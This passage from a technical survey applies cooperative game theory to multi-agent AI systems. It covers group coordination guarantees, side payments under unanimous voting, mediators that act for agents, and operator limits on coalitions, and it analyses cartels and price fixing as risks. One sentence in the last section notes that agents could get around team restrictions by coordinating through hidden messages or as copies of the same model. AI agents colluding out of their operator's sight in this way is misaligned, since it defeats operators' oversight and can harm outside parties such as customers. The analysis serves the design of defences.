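Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, calculate the worst case for larger teams. They average the effect of moving every possible group of a given size to the best joint strategy. At a k-strong equilibrium, no such move can raise the total if the group has at most k members. A linear program then finds the lowest equilibrium total that is consistent with these limits. For tasks that count only once, its solution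 is that n agents achieve at least

(n − 1) / (2n − 1 − k)

of the highest possible total. For 20 agents, this gives the following guarantees.

| Largest group that can coordinate | Guaranteed share of the highest total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from the largest groups. Raising k from 1 to 5 adds 6 percentage points, whereas raising it from 15 to 20 adds 21.

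Larger groups also have more combinations of choices to compare. Ferguson and colleagues simulated 25 agents that revised their choices in groups of one to five. Larger groups reached high totals more regularly, but smaller groups could reach modest totals with fewer comparisons.

Agents that share the operator's objective can still reach a poor outcome if each decides alone. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) studies congestion games in which the delay on each resource rises linearly with the number of users. If each agent minimises its own delay, the total delay can reach 2.5 times the minimum. If each agent instead tries to minimise everyone's total delay but still decides alone, the worst case rises to 3. The best objective for agents that decide alone lowers it only to about 2.01. When agents share the operator's objective,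 letting larger groups decide together also improves the worst case.

### Payments and unanimous votes

Agents with different interests may reject a plan that raises their total payoff because some of them would lose. In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026), agents can sign contracts before they vote. Each contract promises a payment if a particular plan wins. Under the consensus rule, a plan wins only if every agent ranks it first. Otherwise, a default plan takes effect.

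In one of Kavner's examples, five agents choose between the default and a new plan.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| New plan before payments | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Payments if the new plan wins | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| New plan after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Without payments, three agents would lose from the new plan, so the default takes effect. With payments, nobody loses and agent 5 gains 4. If ties go to the new plan, all five vote for it. No group can then do better, because no plan has a higher total and any agent that would get less than its default payoff can veto.

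Kavner proved that a stable combination of votes and contracts always exists under the consensus rule, and that it always selects a plan with the highest total payoff. The method for finding one starts at the default and moves up through the plans with higher totals. At each step, the agents that gain compensate those that would lose, and their gains are always large enough to do so because the total never falls.

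"Strong Nash equilibrium" has an unusual meaning in this result. A group's deviation counts if it benefits at least one member and harms none, and outsiders vote again after seeing the new contracts. If outsiders kept their votes and contracts fixed, as in Aumann's test, a stable combination might not exist.

The method also needs transferable payoffs, enforced contracts, and knowledge of every agent's payoffs. The existence proof does not extend to voting rules in general. Even under consensus, the number of possible plans can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

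Agents may also object to an unequal division. In the example, agent 5 keeps the whole gain, because it could cut any payment that was larger than necessary without losing the recipient's vote. Kavner acknowledges that an agent might hold out for more. If the default gives two agents nothing, for example, the first may refuse a plan that pays it 1 and the other 1,000 to get one that pays it 2 and the other 100.

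Payments can make other arrangements less stable, because they give more groups a reason to deviate. Feldman and Tennenholtz note that when fixed teams choose between identical servers, there may be no equilibrium if team members can pay each other and some teams have more than two members.

A cartel could use the same contracts, since a veto protects only those who can vote. Suppose the new plan in the example leaves a sixth party 10 worse off. The five voters would still adopt it, although the total for all six would fall from 13 to 7. If the sixth party had a vote, it would demand at least 10 to agree. The other five gain only 4 in total, so the default would remain. If the harm were only 3, the five could compensate the sixth party and still gain 1.

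### Mediators that act for agents

In *Strong Mediated Equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) propose a mediator that agents can authorise to act for them. It makes their moves itself, whereas the mediator in Moreno and Wooders's work only sends instructions. It announces in advance what it will do for each possible set of participants. It can't force anyone to take part, and agents that don't join choose their own moves.

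In the downloading game, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both join. If only one joins, it defects on that agent's behalf. Each agent has three options in the new game.

| | B joins | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| **A cooperates itself** | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects itself** | 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

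If both agents join, one that leaves gets at most 0.2. They can't both get more than 0.6, because no cell has a total above 1.2. Joining is therefore a strong equilibrium, even if the agents can base their choices on a shared coin flip. It is also safe, since an agent that joins never gets less than it would by defecting. Both agents defecting without joining is still a Nash equilibrium, but both would gain by joining together.

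The mediator has the same effect as the matching programs in a program equilibrium, but the agents don't need to read each other's code. They need to trust the mediator, and it needs a list of who has joined before it acts. *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz) shows that a mediator's power to prevent group deviations depends on its information.

A mediator can also protect an agent from a hostile pair. In the earlier game with payoffs of 0, 0 and 10, the mediator can play y for agents 1 and 2 and left for agent 3. If agents 1 and 2 both leave, it plays right for agent 3 instead, and the pair can get no more than −1 each. If only one of them leaves, that agent can't get more than 0. Agent 3 already has its highest possible payoff, so no coalition can gain by leaving, and the best outcome is now a strong equilibrium.

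This protection fails if the pair can pretend to join and then act through other accounts. A mediator may also have to carry out threats that hurt its own participants. The survey describes a three-agent game in which each agent gets a payoff of 3 if all three join. If agent 1 or agent 2 leaves alone, the mediator reduces everyone's payoff to zero. If an operator overrode the mediator to avoid this damage, the threat would become less credible.

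The rule that stabilised restraint on the server in the downloading game can stabilise price fixing just as well. If A and B are sellers, the mediator becomes a pricing service that keeps prices high if both join and competes on behalf of a seller who joins alone. Price fixing, which neither seller could sustain in a single round before, is now a strong equilibrium. The sellers' total rises from 0.4 to 1.2, but customers lose 1.2.

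Requiring the outsiders' consent would separate the two cases. The server's other users would agree to the mediator, since they gain 1. Customers would agree only if the sellers paid them at least 1.2, but the sellers gain just 0.8 in total.

If consent isn't practical, the operator could try to break up the group by rewarding the first seller to leave the pricing service. A reward of 0.5 would give that seller 0.7, instead of the 0.6 it would get by staying.

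### Limits on which groups can form

Operators can also restrict contact between agents so that fewer groups can deviate. In the game with payoffs of 0, 0 and 10, preventing agents 1 and 2 from coordinating is enough to make the best outcome stable. In the server example, however, if at most two agents can coordinate, all three may remain on the wrong servers and wait ten times as long as necessary. The operator therefore needs to know which deviations a limit would block, not only how many.

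Another option is to let only fixed teams deviate, which restored stability in the earlier single-round server game. Feldman and Tennenholtz found that when agents choose servers repeatedly, a stable outcome always exists if no team has more than two members, or if every team has at least two. A stable outcome may not exist with one team of three and one agent on its own. Agents could undermine this rule by coordinating with other teams, either through hidden messages or because they are copies of the same model.

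Limits on contact can stop sellers from agreeing on prices, and Keppo and colleagues found that using different kinds of agents can make tacit agreement harder. Once a cartel exists, though, limits on contact may protect it. Suppose three sellers get 1 each by dividing up a market. A seller that undercuts the others alone gains nothing, but any two that undercut the third together get 2 each. If the operator prevents pairs from planning privately, no group that can still form has a reason to break the cartel.

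Contact between sellers and buyers can have the opposite effect. In Ali and Liu's example, two suppliers could no longer sustain high profits once the buyer could pay one of them secretly. An operator that wants to break up a cartel may therefore do better to let buyers make private offers to its members, even if it blocks private messages among the sellers.
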